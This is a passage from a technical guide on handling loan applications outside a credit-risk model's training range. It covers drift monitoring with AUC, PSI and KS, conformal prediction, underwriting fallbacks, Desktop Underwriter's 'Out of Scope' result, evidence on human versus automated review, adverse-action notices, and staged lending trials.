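samesame's *How to*, a guide to a Python package for monitoring models, demonstrates this on the home equity data described earlier. It treats 7,683 lower-risk borrowers as the training group and 2,188 higher-risk borrowers as the new one. The AUC is 100%, which is unsurprising because the classifier can use the risk estimate that defined the groups.

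The method is less sensitive when only a few applications are unusual. Suppose that 2% of this month's applicants ask for $40,000 and the rest are like past borrowers. A perfect classifier can recognise the 2% and has to guess about the others, so its AUC is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 50% = 51%. The lender would learn more from reading the applications with the highest scores than from the AUC.

The classifier must also score cases it did not train on, or noise may look like change. In Wang's simulation of a deteriorated model, the old and new applicants had identical feature distributions by construction, but the reported AUC was 64%.

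samesame's guide adds a test of whether the model's predicted PDs have risen, which needs no repayment data. It interprets a change in features without a rise in PDs as a sign that outcomes have not shifted. That is unsafe above the training maximum, where the tree ensemble's PDs would barely change whatever the borrowers later do.

### Disagreement among models

The lender can also score each application with several models and flag applications on which the models disagree. This method assumes that models diverge where training data are missing, but several tree ensembles may not.

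In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) explain why neural networks can fail too. They prove that as one feature grows without limit, a ReLU network's prediction approaches a fixed value, and so do four common measures of uncertainty, including two that measure disagreement within an ensemble. Under an additional condition, the probability of one class approaches 1. This extends Hein and colleagues' result to a single growing input, such as the loan amount. The proof requires every feature to affect every output of the network in the outermost region, and it does not cover categorical features.

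Suppose two networks both predict a PD of 8.3% at $10,000, and their log-odds rise by 0.2 and 0.3 per extra $1,000. They predict 40% and 65% at $20,000, but 97.3% and 99.9% at $40,000. An alarm that required a difference of at least 5 percentage points would therefore flag the $20,000 loan but not the $40,000 loan. If one network's log-odds fell while the other's rose, their predictions would still disagree at large loan amounts. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on synthetic data, an ensemble trained to keep its members different had fewer regions of fixed uncertainty.

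Disagreement among neural networks can work well for detecting applications moderately far outside the training range. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compared uncertainty measures as detectors of unfamiliar data. For ensembles of neural networks, the measure based on disagreement was the best on every dataset. It was not always the best for boosted trees, and the paper suggests that this is because trees do not extrapolate.

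The example lender has an easier option, which is to compare the PDs from the three models of different types it already has. They are 3.6 percentage points apart at $15,000 and 42 points apart at $40,000, and a 42-point spread is a good reason to distrust all three models at that amount.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible outcomes, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the true one. For a 90% guarantee, the example lender could proceed as follows:

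1. Hold back 1,000 past loans that the model did not train on.
2. Give each an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what happened. This equals the PD for a repaid loan and 1 − PD for a default.
3. Sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the cut-off. The method uses (1,000 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. For a new application, include each outcome whose error score would not exceed the cut-off.

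About 6.3% of the lender's past loans defaulted, so roughly 937 of the 1,000 scores are the PDs of repaid loans, and the cut-off lies among them. If the cut-off is 12%, the tree ensemble's PD of 8.3% produces the set "repaid" for the $40,000 loan, as it does for a $10,000 loan.

The guarantee is also weak when defaults are rare. A lender that predicted "repaid" for everyone would be right 93.7% of the time and exceed the 90% target without identifying a single default.

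The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new application is like one more random draw from the pool of held-back loans. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when this assumption fails because the held-back cases include too many from a group with small errors, the cut-off is too low for the new cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models that predict kidney disease. Four met a 90% target on patients from the original dataset. On a different group of patients, the sets contained the true answer only 21% to 25% of the time, depending on the model.

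*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting the held-back cases to resemble the new ones. *KMM-CP* (2026) makes explicit that the new cases must lie where there are held-back cases, which is the overlap condition again. When an application's own weight is large enough, the method returns both outcomes, "repaid or default". That is correct for a $40,000 loan, but it doesn't help the lender decide. If the software caps the weight, the lender may get a narrower set without the guarantee.

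Conformal methods are more useful for choosing a detector's threshold. The lender can flag an application if fewer than 1% of held-back loans were at least as far from their nearest neighbours as the application is from its own. If ordinary applications and the held-back loans are exchangeable, this limits false alarms to about 1% of ordinary applications, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unusual ones. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026), which uses credit data, notes that the guarantee applies to each detector separately. A lender with five detectors at 1% each might therefore flag up to 5% of its ordinary applicants.

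For the example lender, the range check and one distance measure on a few features are probably enough. Each extra detector adds false alarms that someone has to investigate.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly monitor changes in their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). They divide a variable into bins and compare each bin's share of current applications with its share of the training data:

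PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is bin j's share in training and Pⱼ is its share now. By the usual convention, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

These levels are rules of thumb. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that the levels don't account for the number of bins or applications. With ten equal bins and 1,000 applications a month, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.009. With 100 applications the average is about 0.09, so the alarm would go off in roughly a third of months when nothing had changed. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, can flag trivial changes when samples are large. In the review's example, a lender's share of male applicants rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000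 people in each sample. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although the change has no practical importance.

Now suppose that 2% of the example lender's applications are for $40,000, and the other 98% are distributed as before. The lender uses ten bins that each held 10% of the training loans, and the top bin has no upper limit. The top bin's share rises to 11.8%, and each of the other nine falls to 9.8%:

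PSI = 9 × (0.098 − 0.10) × ln(0.98) + (0.118 − 0.10) × ln(1.18) = 0.0004 + 0.0030 = 0.003

This PSI is far below the alarm level and smaller than chance alone would usually produce in a month with 1,000 applications. Yet the 2% of applications that are for $40,000 make up 14% of the money requested, since they contribute $800 to the average request (0.02 × $40,000) and the $5,000 applications contribute $4,900 (0.98 × $5,000). The PSI would not reach 0.10 until about 12.5% of applications were for $40,000, and they would then make up 53% of the money requested.

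Adding a bin for amounts above $10,000 makes the change visible, but that bin's training share is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The PSI then becomes infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Analysts often avoid this by substituting a small number for the zero, but the result then depends on the number they choose.

| Calculation (illustrative) | PSI |
|---|---:|
| Ten bins by number of applications, top bin open-ended | 0.003 |
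| Extra bin above $10,000, training share set to 0.1% | 0.06 |
| Extra bin above $10,000, training share set to 0.01% | 0.11 |
| Extra bin above $10,000, training share set to 0.0001% | 0.20 |
| Ten bins by money requested, top bin open-ended | 0.12 |

The last row compares shares of money instead of shares of applications, using bins that each held a tenth of the money lent in the training data. Its value exceeds the 0.10 alarm threshold without relying on an arbitrary constant.

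A simple way to monitor out-of-range applications is to count range-check failures. For example, a lender that receives 1,000 applications a month might report 20 above the limit, worth $800,000 in total. The report should separate failures by reason and sales channel, since 20 from one building contractor need a different response from 20 typing errors. A count of zero may mean that nobody applied for more than the limit or that the check has stopped working. The lender can find out which by regularly submitting a dummy application above the limit, such as one for $40,000.

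Detection and monitoring should use the requested amount as the applicant entered it, because a PSI calculated on the tree ensemble's PDs could miss a shift in requested amounts entirely.

### Waiting for defaults

To check whether the PDs are right, the lender has to compare them with repayments, because changes in applications don't show this. It has to make the comparison separately for each amount band and each month in which it made loans. The comparison should include loans above the permitted range that the lender approved by other means.

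If a loan counts as in default once it is 90 days late, and the first payment is due after one month, no loan can default before about month four. Most defaults come later, so the lender should compare groups of loans at the same age. The next table does this for the $8,001–$9,000 band.

| Share of loans in default (illustrative) | By month 6 | By month 12 | By month 18 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loans made in the first half-year | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
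| Loans made in the second half-year | 1.7% | 5.0% | too early |
| Loans made in the third half-year | 2.5% | too early | too early |

Default rises across each row simply because the loans age. Within each column, each new group has a higher default rate than the previous one had at the same age, which is the warning sign. A single default rate for the whole band could hide this, since the newest loans have had little time to default.

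Dropping unfinished loans creates a different error. Suppose that after a year, 30 of 1,000 borrowers have defaulted, 100 have repaid early and 870 are still paying. The default rate is 3% of all loans but 23% of finished ones. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* was limited to LendingClub data that excluded unfinished loans, and could not determine how much of the rise in defaults between the 2013 and 2016 loans came from this exclusion.

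Small bands take even longer to judge. Suppose the example lender makes 20 loans a month in its top band and expects 2.7% of them to default within a year, or about 6 of a year's 240 loans. If the risk were twice as high, about 13 would default, which would rarely happen by chance if the 2.7% estimate were right. But the lender would have to wait two years to make this comparison, until the last of those loans was twelve months old.

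Early missed payments can warn the lender before final defaults are known. A missed first payment appears within weeks and often points to fraud or to a payment the borrower could never afford. The share of loans 30 days late after three or six months also helps if the lender knows how it has related to final defaults. That relation may differ for large loans. A borrower who keeps $8,000 of a $40,000 loan in the bank can make five monthly payments of $1,387 from it, so the loan may look safer in its first months than it is.

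### How overall figures hide a bad band

Suppose a lender without a range check makes 9,800 loans of $5,000 and 200 loans of $40,000. The model's predictions are accurate for the small loans but badly wrong for the large ones.

| Illustrative results | $5,000 loans | $40,000 loans | All loans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted default rate | 6.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Actual default rate | 6.3% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
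| Predicted profit | $3.66 million | $0.48 million | $4.14 million |
| Actual profit | $3.66 million | −$0.48 million | $3.18 million |

The overall default rate is about 0.3 percentage points above the prediction, which could easily be chance. Profit is 23% lower than predicted, and the whole shortfall comes from 2% of the loans.

Measures of ranking can be even more misleading. In symbols, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is:

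KS = maximum over t of |F_good(t) − F_bad(t)|

F_good(t) is the share of good borrowers whose predicted PD is at most t, and F_bad(t) is the same share for bad borrowers. The KS is the largest gap between the two. Suppose that, among the small loans, the gap is largest at a PD of 6.5%, where F_good is 65% and F_bad is 35%, so the KS is 30%. Adding the large loans raises the KS to at least 31.6%, because they default more often than average and their predicted PD of 8.3% puts them on the correct side of 6.5%. The KS doesn't measure the error in their predicted PD, which should have been 25%.

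When the KS falls, Wang's procedure helps to find the cause. It first resamples the old and new loans many times to get a confidence interval for the percentage change. In Wang's simulations, the alarm level is a fall of 20%, and the lender investigates further only if the whole interval is beyond that level. If the KS falls by 20.5% but the interval includes 20%, the lender only monitors the model more often.

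The next step separates products and channels that exist in only one of the two periods, and adjusts for changes in the mix of the rest. In one simulation, the KS fell from 68.9% to 55.0% after one segment left and another entered. Among the loans common to both periods, the KS fell by only 1.4% of its earlier value, so the procedure stopped there. If a large fall remains, the lender reweights the old loans to match the new borrowers' features. In another simulation, the KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%, and reweighting the old loans gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained the fall.

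Loans above $10,000 would be a new segment, so the procedure would remove them before evaluating the model. The large loans could therefore lose money while the procedure correctly showed that the model still worked for small ones. Wang recommends monitoring each new segment separately and, if it is large enough to matter, giving it its own approval cut-offs or temporarily limiting its volume.

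## Deciding applications the model should not score

The lender still has to decide any application that the range check stops. The lender should first ask the applicant to confirm the amount, since some requests for $40,000 are typing errors. If the amount is right, the lender needs a fallback. Most fallbacks don't supply the missing PD, and they differ in cost and in how they fail.

### The possible fallbacks

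| Fallback | What it rests on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | A fixed policy, with no evidence about the applicant | Lost profit on good large loans |
| Offer the largest amount in range | PDs the lender has checked against past loans | The applicant may need the full amount |
| Send to an underwriter | Documents, a conversation and the underwriter's experience | Staff time and delay |
| Use a separate model or rules for large loans | Outcomes of large loans, or an affordability calculation | Data, development and separate validation |
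| Require collateral or a guarantor | The value of an asset, or another person's finances | Valuation and legal work |
| Keep the score and add a margin | The out-of-range PD and a number the lender picks | Little to run, possibly a lot in defaults |

Suppose the applicant requesting $40,000 earns $5,000 a month, has $1,000 of it left after tax, housing, existing debts and other necessary spending, and wants to renovate a house. At the lender's 15% interest rate, the monthly payment over 36 months would be $1,387.

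Declining is often the right decision at these amounts. The loan has an expected profit of $880 if model 2 is right and an expected loss of $9,600 if model 1 is right. If those were the only possibilities, the lender would have to be about 92% sure of model 2 before lending made sense. But a lender that declines every application for these amounts learns nothing about large loans and turns away people who could easily repay $40,000.

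The lender can offer a smaller loan, of a size it has evidence about. The model may score loans up to $9,000, and with a written exception the lender could offer its usual maximum of $10,000. That would not cover a $40,000 renovation, so the applicant might take the $10,000 and borrow the other $30,000 elsewhere, perhaps at 25% interest. The two payments would then total about $1,540 a month, more than the payment on the loan the lender refused. The model's PD of 8.3% for the $10,000 loan does not account for this second debt, and the lender's check on total exposure covers only its own loans.

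The lender can check whether this happens. If some past borrowers received much less than they requested, it can look up their later borrowing in credit bureau files and compare their default rate with that of people who received the full amount. The lender can also ask what the money is for, and make the smaller offer only if $10,000 would pay for something useful by itself, such as repairing the roof.

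An underwriter can examine payslips, bank statements and the builder's quote, and may find that the essential work costs only $20,000. But if a review takes five hours at $60 an hour and the lender approves one application in three, it spends $900 on reviews for each loan it makes. That is more than the $880 expected profit under model 2.

A separate statistical model would be the best fallback if the lender had outcomes for large loans, but it currently has none. It could buy a model from a lender that does, though that lender's customers may differ. Written rules are more realistic for now. The US Small Business Administration also has a separate track for larger loans. One simple rule is that the loan payment must not exceed the money the applicant has left each month. With $1,000 left each month, this applicant can borrow at most about $28,800 over 36 months, even if they set nothing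 aside for emergencies. The rule doesn't produce a PD, so it can justify refusing a loan but not approving one. It also fails if the applicant understates their spending.

Collateral mainly reduces the loss after a default. Suppose, as before, that the lender can collect at most $6,000 from a defaulting borrower, and that the applicant also pledges a car that would bring in $16,000 after costs. The loss on default falls from $34,000 to $18,000, and the break-even PD rises from 12.4% to 21.1%. Under model 2, an expected loss of about $480 becomes an expected profit of about $1,700. Under model 1, the lender still expects to lose $6,600 and would need to recover $35,200 of the $40,000 to break even. Used-car prices may fall in the same recession that causes the defaults, and a borrower who loses the car may lose a job that depends on it.

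A guarantor helps most when their finances are separate from the borrower's. If the borrower's probability of default is 13.6% and the guarantor fails to pay in one out of five of those defaults, the lender goes unpaid 2.7% of the time. If the guarantor shares the borrower's household income and fails to pay in seven out of ten, the lender goes unpaid 9.5% of the time. US rules allow a lender to require a guarantor when the applicant doesn't qualify alone, but the lender can't insist that the guarantor be the applicant's spouse.

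Keeping the score and adding a margin is the weakest choice. The tree ensemble's PD of 8.3% is 8.4 percentage points below break-even, so the lender would approve the loan with a margin of 5 points and refuse it with a margin of 10. It has no data that favour either number. It could charge more interest instead, but a repaid loan would have to earn 20% of its amount to cover a PD of 25%, and 60% to cover a PD of 50%. A higher rate also raises the payment and may put off applicants with better offers elsewhere. The law can also limit the rate. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender that brought back loan officers after two and a half years of fully automated decisions, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates limited how far its AI model could offset high risk.

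This applicant cannot afford the loan, because the payment is $1,387 and they have only $1,000 to spare. Taking a car as collateral or charging a higher rate would not change that. If the applicant had $3,000 to spare, the decision would be harder, and an underwriter's review with collateral would probably be the most defensible way to make the loan.

### How Desktop Underwriter handles cases it cannot assess

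Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from US lenders, runs an automated system called Desktop Underwriter (DU), which normally estimates the risk of serious delinquency and returns a recommendation. DU can also return "Out of Scope", which means it cannot underwrite the particular product, mortgage or borrower. The lender must then underwrite the mortgage manually. Homebuyer.com's *Fannie Mae Guidelines* reproduces this rule, dated April 2009, and Fannie Mae's *Chapter B3-2, Desktop Underwriter (DU)* still lists it in the current Selling Guide.

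The rule doesn't list specific triggers, but other documents give examples. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2018), borrowers who have a credit score but only medical accounts in their credit file get this result, because those accounts don't provide enough information for a robust credit evaluation. Older training slides from Enact, a mortgage insurer, add balloon terms longer than 30 years and some loans whose combined loan-to-value ratio exceeds 105%.

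DU has separate results for loans that it can assess but that fail for another reason. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) covers loans that have acceptable credit risk but break an eligibility rule, and Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* covers loans that DU rates as too risky.

| DU result | Meaning | What the lender does next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve/Ineligible | Credit risk is acceptable, but the loan falls outside Fannie Mae's eligibility rules or current preferences | Checks the data, considers whether the reason adds risk, and may change the loan and resubmit it or underwrite it manually |
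| Refer with Caution | The loan fails the credit risk standards | May underwrite it manually if the product allows |
| Out of Scope | DU cannot underwrite the loan | Must underwrite it manually |

The example lender's software should also distinguish "too risky" from "unable to assess", because the two need different reviews and different letters to the applicant. A single "refer" status would not show which one applies.

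A mortgage that is too large for Fannie Mae to buy can still receive a credit assessment. In 2027, the limit for a one-unit home will be $855,400 in most of the United States. Windsor Mortgage's *Prime Jumbo 2 AUS Guide* (2026), a rule set for large mortgages, requires DU's findings and accepts an Approve/Ineligible result when the loan amount is the reason, but it does not accept Out of Scope. Accepting Approve/Ineligible may be reasonable for a $900,000 mortgage, because that is only 5% above the limit and the limit restricts what Fannie Mae may buy, not necessarily what DU can assess. The example lender's applicant wants a loan four times as large as any the lender has made, so Out of Scope is the better result to copy.

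For a manually underwritten mortgage, Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) makes the lender responsible for evaluating the delinquency risk, checking the credit information, assessing the property and documenting the whole assessment. Fannie Mae allows total debt payments of up to 50% of income for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter (DU), its automated underwriting system, but no more than 45% for most manual loans. Its *Selling Policy Communications* lists revised credit score and reserve requirements for manually underwritten loans that Fannie Mae buys from 22 February 2027.

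Fannie Mae advises lenders who want a more precise recommendation to submit the loan to Desktop Underwriter (DU), its automated underwriting system, and does not present manual review as the more accurate method.

A system like this can also stop applications by mistake. In 2020 DU wrongly returned Out of Scope for a loan programme run by Virginia Housing (2021), a state housing agency, until Fannie Mae corrected the error. The programme didn't allow manual underwriting, so the normal fallback was unavailable. The example lender should check that staff have a usable procedure for every reason its software can give for stopping an application.

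### Whether human review is safer

The evidence for sending unusual applications to a person is mixed. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared automated and manual underwriting of US car loans from 2018 to 2022, before and after the pandemic began.

At Nissan's finance company, the chance of automated underwriting jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 percentage points at a score of 660 and 24 percentage points at 700. People just above and just below these scores should be much alike, so Khoei could use the jumps to separate the effect of automation from differences between borrowers. The sample contained 179,968 loans.

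Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans had similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were more likely to default than manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 and 14.3 points within 36.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. In the main analysis, crossing a threshold changed the chance of automation by about 8 percentage points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in it, more than tenfold. Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both automation and human review. These estimates were smaller, with defaults within 36 months rising by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders. The increase in early defaults was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores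 or large loans relative to the car's value.

Khoei argues that underwriters did better because they knew about layoffs and realised that government relief had inflated credit scores, while the automated systems had to wait for new repayment data. The gap narrowed later, which fits this account. But underwriters also approved smaller and shorter loans than the automated systems did after the pandemic began, so some of their advantage may have come from lending less, which a lender can do with a fixed rule.

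The shift in this study was in the economy, not in loan size. Underwriters in 2020 could read news about layoffs, but the example lender's underwriters have no similar source of information about how its customers would repay $40,000. If they have only approved loans of up to $10,000, their experience has the same limit as the model's data.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) examined 140,000 car loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to a person or a machine for underwriting. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default. In the paper's later version, people and machines performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where underwriters' incentives were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

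This result should worry a lender that sends its hardest cases to people, but it doesn't show that the model should score those cases instead. The experiment compared the methods on the lender's normal business, and the example lender's model has no data for $40,000 loans.

People may do best when they add information to a model's assessment. At the Chinese lender, the AI model recommended whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviewed the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on loans approved in 2024, the officers earned more profit on average than the AI's terms would have, mainly by changing the loan amount. Officers increased profit more when they recorded information that was hard to put in a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why there had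 been a lawsuit. They increased it less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours.

The profit under the AI's terms is hypothetical because nobody made those loans, and the study did not separately examine loan amounts beyond the AI's training data. The study's findings on incentives still apply to the example lender. In July 2024, the company in the study began to consider loan quality explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more.

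Human review also has limited capacity. In Khoei's study, lenders that used both automated and human underwriting cut the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began, which Khoei attributes to the difficulty of hiring and training underwriters. If the example lender gets 20 out-of-range applications a month and each takes five hours, reviewing them takes 100 hours a month. A partnership with a building contractor could raise that to 500 hours. The lender should decide beforehand whether to delay or refuse applications that exceed its review capacity, because otherwise reviewers will start to rush.

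### What the reviewer should see

If the underwriter's screen shows a PD of 8.3% for the $40,000 loan, that number may influence the review even with a warning next to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

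A PD sways an underwriter more than a number from a wheel of fortune because it looks relevant. Suppose an underwriter would have estimated a PD of 22% alone, but sees the model's 8.3% and settles halfway between, at about 15%. The loan now seems to have an expected profit of about $440, whereas at 22% it has an expected loss of about $1,540. The lender would record this as an independent human decision, although the out-of-range score determined the result.

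All the officers in Chen and colleagues' study saw the AI's recommendation, so the results can't show how they would have decided without it. In the car-loan process Khoei describes, the analyst doesn't see all the factors behind the automated recommendation and evaluates the application independently. The example lender could go further and hide the PD until the underwriter has recorded a decision and the reasons for it. It should also hide risk grades, suggested interest rates and anything else its software derives from the PD.

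The underwriter needs to know why the application is there, for example that the lender has made only 20 loans above $9,500 and none above $10,000. Beyond that, the most useful information concerns the applicant's ability to make this payment:

- verified income, existing debts and the money left each month after a payment of $1,387
- what would happen to that budget if income fell or one earner lost a job
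- how the applicant has repaid large debts to other lenders, such as a car loan with a similar payment
- the purpose of the loan, with quotes or invoices, and whether a smaller amount would do

The model's PD for the same person at $5,000 can also help the underwriter, because that amount is within the training range and the PD reflects the person's repayment history. The screen should label it as a PD for a different loan. After recording a first decision, the underwriter could see the three models' PDs of 8.3%, 13.6% and 50%. Together they give a better idea of how uncertain the model-based estimates are than any one of them would.

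### Language models that draft credit memos

A credit memo summarises an application and recommends a decision. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that banks were letting AI score borrowers and draft these memos, often without updating their own rules. Mortgage lenders have some guidance from Fannie Mae, which in April 2026 issued a governance framework for lenders' and servicers' use of AI and updated it in October.

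A language model can save the underwriter hours by extracting figures from bank statements, recalculating the monthly budget and listing missing documents. Staff can check this work against the originals, but the language model's recommendation is harder to check. If the lender gives it the file with the PD of 8.3%, it may present that number as a finding in its memo and base its recommendation on it. The underwriter would then see the credit model's out-of-range estimate again, with a fluent explanation attached.

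Removing the PD from the file would make the memo more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. The memo counts as a second opinion on a $40,000 loan only if the lender has tested the language model on loans of about that size. The test would use old applications from another lender, with the outcomes hidden, and compare the predicted default rates with the actual ones. Measuring a default rate of about 20% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 680 loans, by the formula the example lender used to set its permitted range.

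Public loan data are a poor choice for this test because a language model may have been trained on them. LendingClub's past loans and their outcomes, for example, have been online for years. Loans that reached their final outcome after the language model's training ended would be safer. The lender should also test the exact version and instructions it will use, and repeat the test when either changes. Several memos from one language model are likely to contain the same mistakes, so the lender shouldn't count them as separate opinions.

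### What the lender must tell the applicant

In the United States, the main rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies to banks and other lenders. The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Refusing to lend roughly the amount requested is an adverse action unless the lender makes a counter-offer and the applicant accepts it. If the example lender offers $9,000 and the applicant doesn't accept, the lender must send an adverse-action notice within 90 days of the offer. It can avoid sending a second letter by including the notice with the offer.

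The notice must give the specific main reasons or explain the applicant's right to ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. If the range check caused the refusal, the notice should name the amount, as in "You requested $40,000, and we do not make personal loans above $10,000." If an underwriter refused because of affordability, the reason might be "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a choice on the regulation's sample form.

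Many systems automatically generate the reasons in a decision letter from the features that most raised the applicant's PD. An applicant whom the range check stopped might then receive a letter that wrongly cites recent credit enquiries, although the model's score played no part in the decision. The applicant might spend months trying to fix the wrong problem. The lender can use the log of range-check reasons to write an accurate letter.

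If information in a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report, explain the applicant's rights to a free copy and to dispute errors, and disclose any credit score it used. A lender that refuses an application only because of the amount, before obtaining a report, doesn't have to do this. Displaying the maximum loan amount on the application form would prevent many of these refusals.

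In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The rules still apply if an employee confirms every refusal but has no real authority to change the result.

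The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, sets further requirements for most consumer loans of up to €100,000. A lender must tell a rejected applicant about the rejection without delay and, where relevant, that it assessed creditworthiness by automated means. The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation and a human review of both the assessment and the decision.

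The directive is less clear about range checks, since comparing $40,000 with a fixed maximum arguably doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. The GDPR may still apply to the automatic refusal. The lender's simplest course is to give the amount as the reason and let the applicant ask for a person to review the case. That person must be able to do more than repeat the limit, for instance by correcting a mistyped amount, offering a smaller loan or sending the application to an underwriter.

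## Raising the limit with new evidence

The example lender will have no outcomes for loans above $10,000 until it makes some. It can run the first ones as a trial, setting the amount, the number of loans, the acceptable loss and the rule for continuing beforehand. A trial big enough to be useful takes years, so the lender will also want to learn what it can from repeat customers and other lenders.

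### A staged trial

The lender repeats the same steps at each new amount:

1. Choose the next maximum, for example $15,000.
2. Decide who is eligible. The minimum is a verified income, a payment the applicant can afford and no sign of fraud.
3. Cap the number of trial loans, each borrower's total debt to the lender and the share of loans from any one sales channel.
4. Set a loss budget, and stop making trial loans when it runs out.
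5. Approve some eligible applicants at random, including some whom an underwriter would refuse.
6. Wait for the outcomes.
7. Add the trial loans to the data, refit the models, and decide whether to raise the maximum again, repeat the stage or go back.

The first stage of raising the limit should take place below the old maximum. The lender has made only 200 loans of more than $9,000, and it needs 314 to estimate their probability of default (PD) to within 3 percentage points. Making the other 114 would add little risk.

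Small steps limit the damage if the loans go badly, but they reveal little about the shape of the curve. The next table shows how many loans at each amount would tell model 1 from model 2, the two formulas from the amount sweep, with a 5% chance of picking the wrong one whichever is true. The number is roughly:

n = [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)]²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two predicted PDs.

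| Loan amount (illustrative) | PD, model 1 | PD, model 2 | Loans needed | Total lent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $12,500 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 10,300 | $129 million |
| $15,000 | 11.9% | 9.6% | 2,000 | $30 million |
| $20,000 | 16.8% | 10.7% | 340 | $6.8 million |
| $40,000 | 50.0% | 13.6% | 15 | $0.6 million |

To tell the models apart at $12,500, the lender would need more loans than it has made in its whole history. At $40,000 it would need 15, because the models' predictions are so far apart. Going straight to $40,000 would still be risky, because 15 loans could rule out model 1 but would leave the PD very uncertain, and each default could cost $34,000. The loans at $15,000 are instead meant to measure the PD at that amount directly, without relying on a formula. A sensible compromise might be to make most of the trial loans at the next step and a handful at a much larger amount, to people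 who can clearly afford the payment.

Random approval avoids the selective labels that would result if underwriters picked every trial loan. Suppose 200 eligible people ask for $15,000, and an underwriter would approve 120 and refuse 80. The lender approves all 120 and a random 20 of the 80. Eight of the 120 default, as do five of the 20. The raw default rate is 13 out of 140, or 9.3%. But each of the 20 represents four of the 80, so the estimate for all eligible applicants is (8 + 4 × 5) / 200 = 14%. At a PD of 25%, the expected cost of this information is the $18,000 total expected loss on the 20 randomly approved loans. The estimate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way because it depends so heavily on those 20 loans.

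A default harms the borrower as well as the lender. The random draw should therefore leave out anyone whose budget can't cover the payment, even though the trial will then produce no data on them.

The people in the trial may also differ from later customers. Someone who asks for $15,000 when the advertised maximum is $10,000 may not resemble someone who responds to an advertisement for $15,000 loans. Before a general launch, the lender could advertise the new maximum in one region and compare the borrowers there with those in the trial.

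Refitting the models with the trial loans doesn't remove the original problem. The tree ensemble's predictions are still flat, but starting at $15,000 instead of $10,000. The lender should extend the permitted range only to the largest amount that passes its test for number of loans, and only for the kinds of borrower in the trial.

### Rules for stopping

The lender should write the stopping rules before making the first loan, so that the results can't influence them. A rule for harm can apply at any time. For example, the lender might make 50 loans of $15,000 and pause all further trial loans at the tenth default. If it loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the loss budget is $90,000. Ten or more of the 50 loans will default only about 2% of the time if the true PD is 9.6%, as model 2 predicts, and about 84% of the time if it is 25%.

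Defaults arrive slowly, though, and a lender that keeps lending can commit far more than its budget before the tenth one. It could instead make 50 loans and wait until they are all a year old before making more. Pausing the trial if four of those loans default in the first year would be a useful but weak check. In the lender's existing $8,001–$9,000 band, roughly a third of defaults came in the first year. If large loans follow the same timing, the rule would give a false alarm about 7% of the time at a PD of 9.6% and would catch a PD of 25% about 57% of the time.

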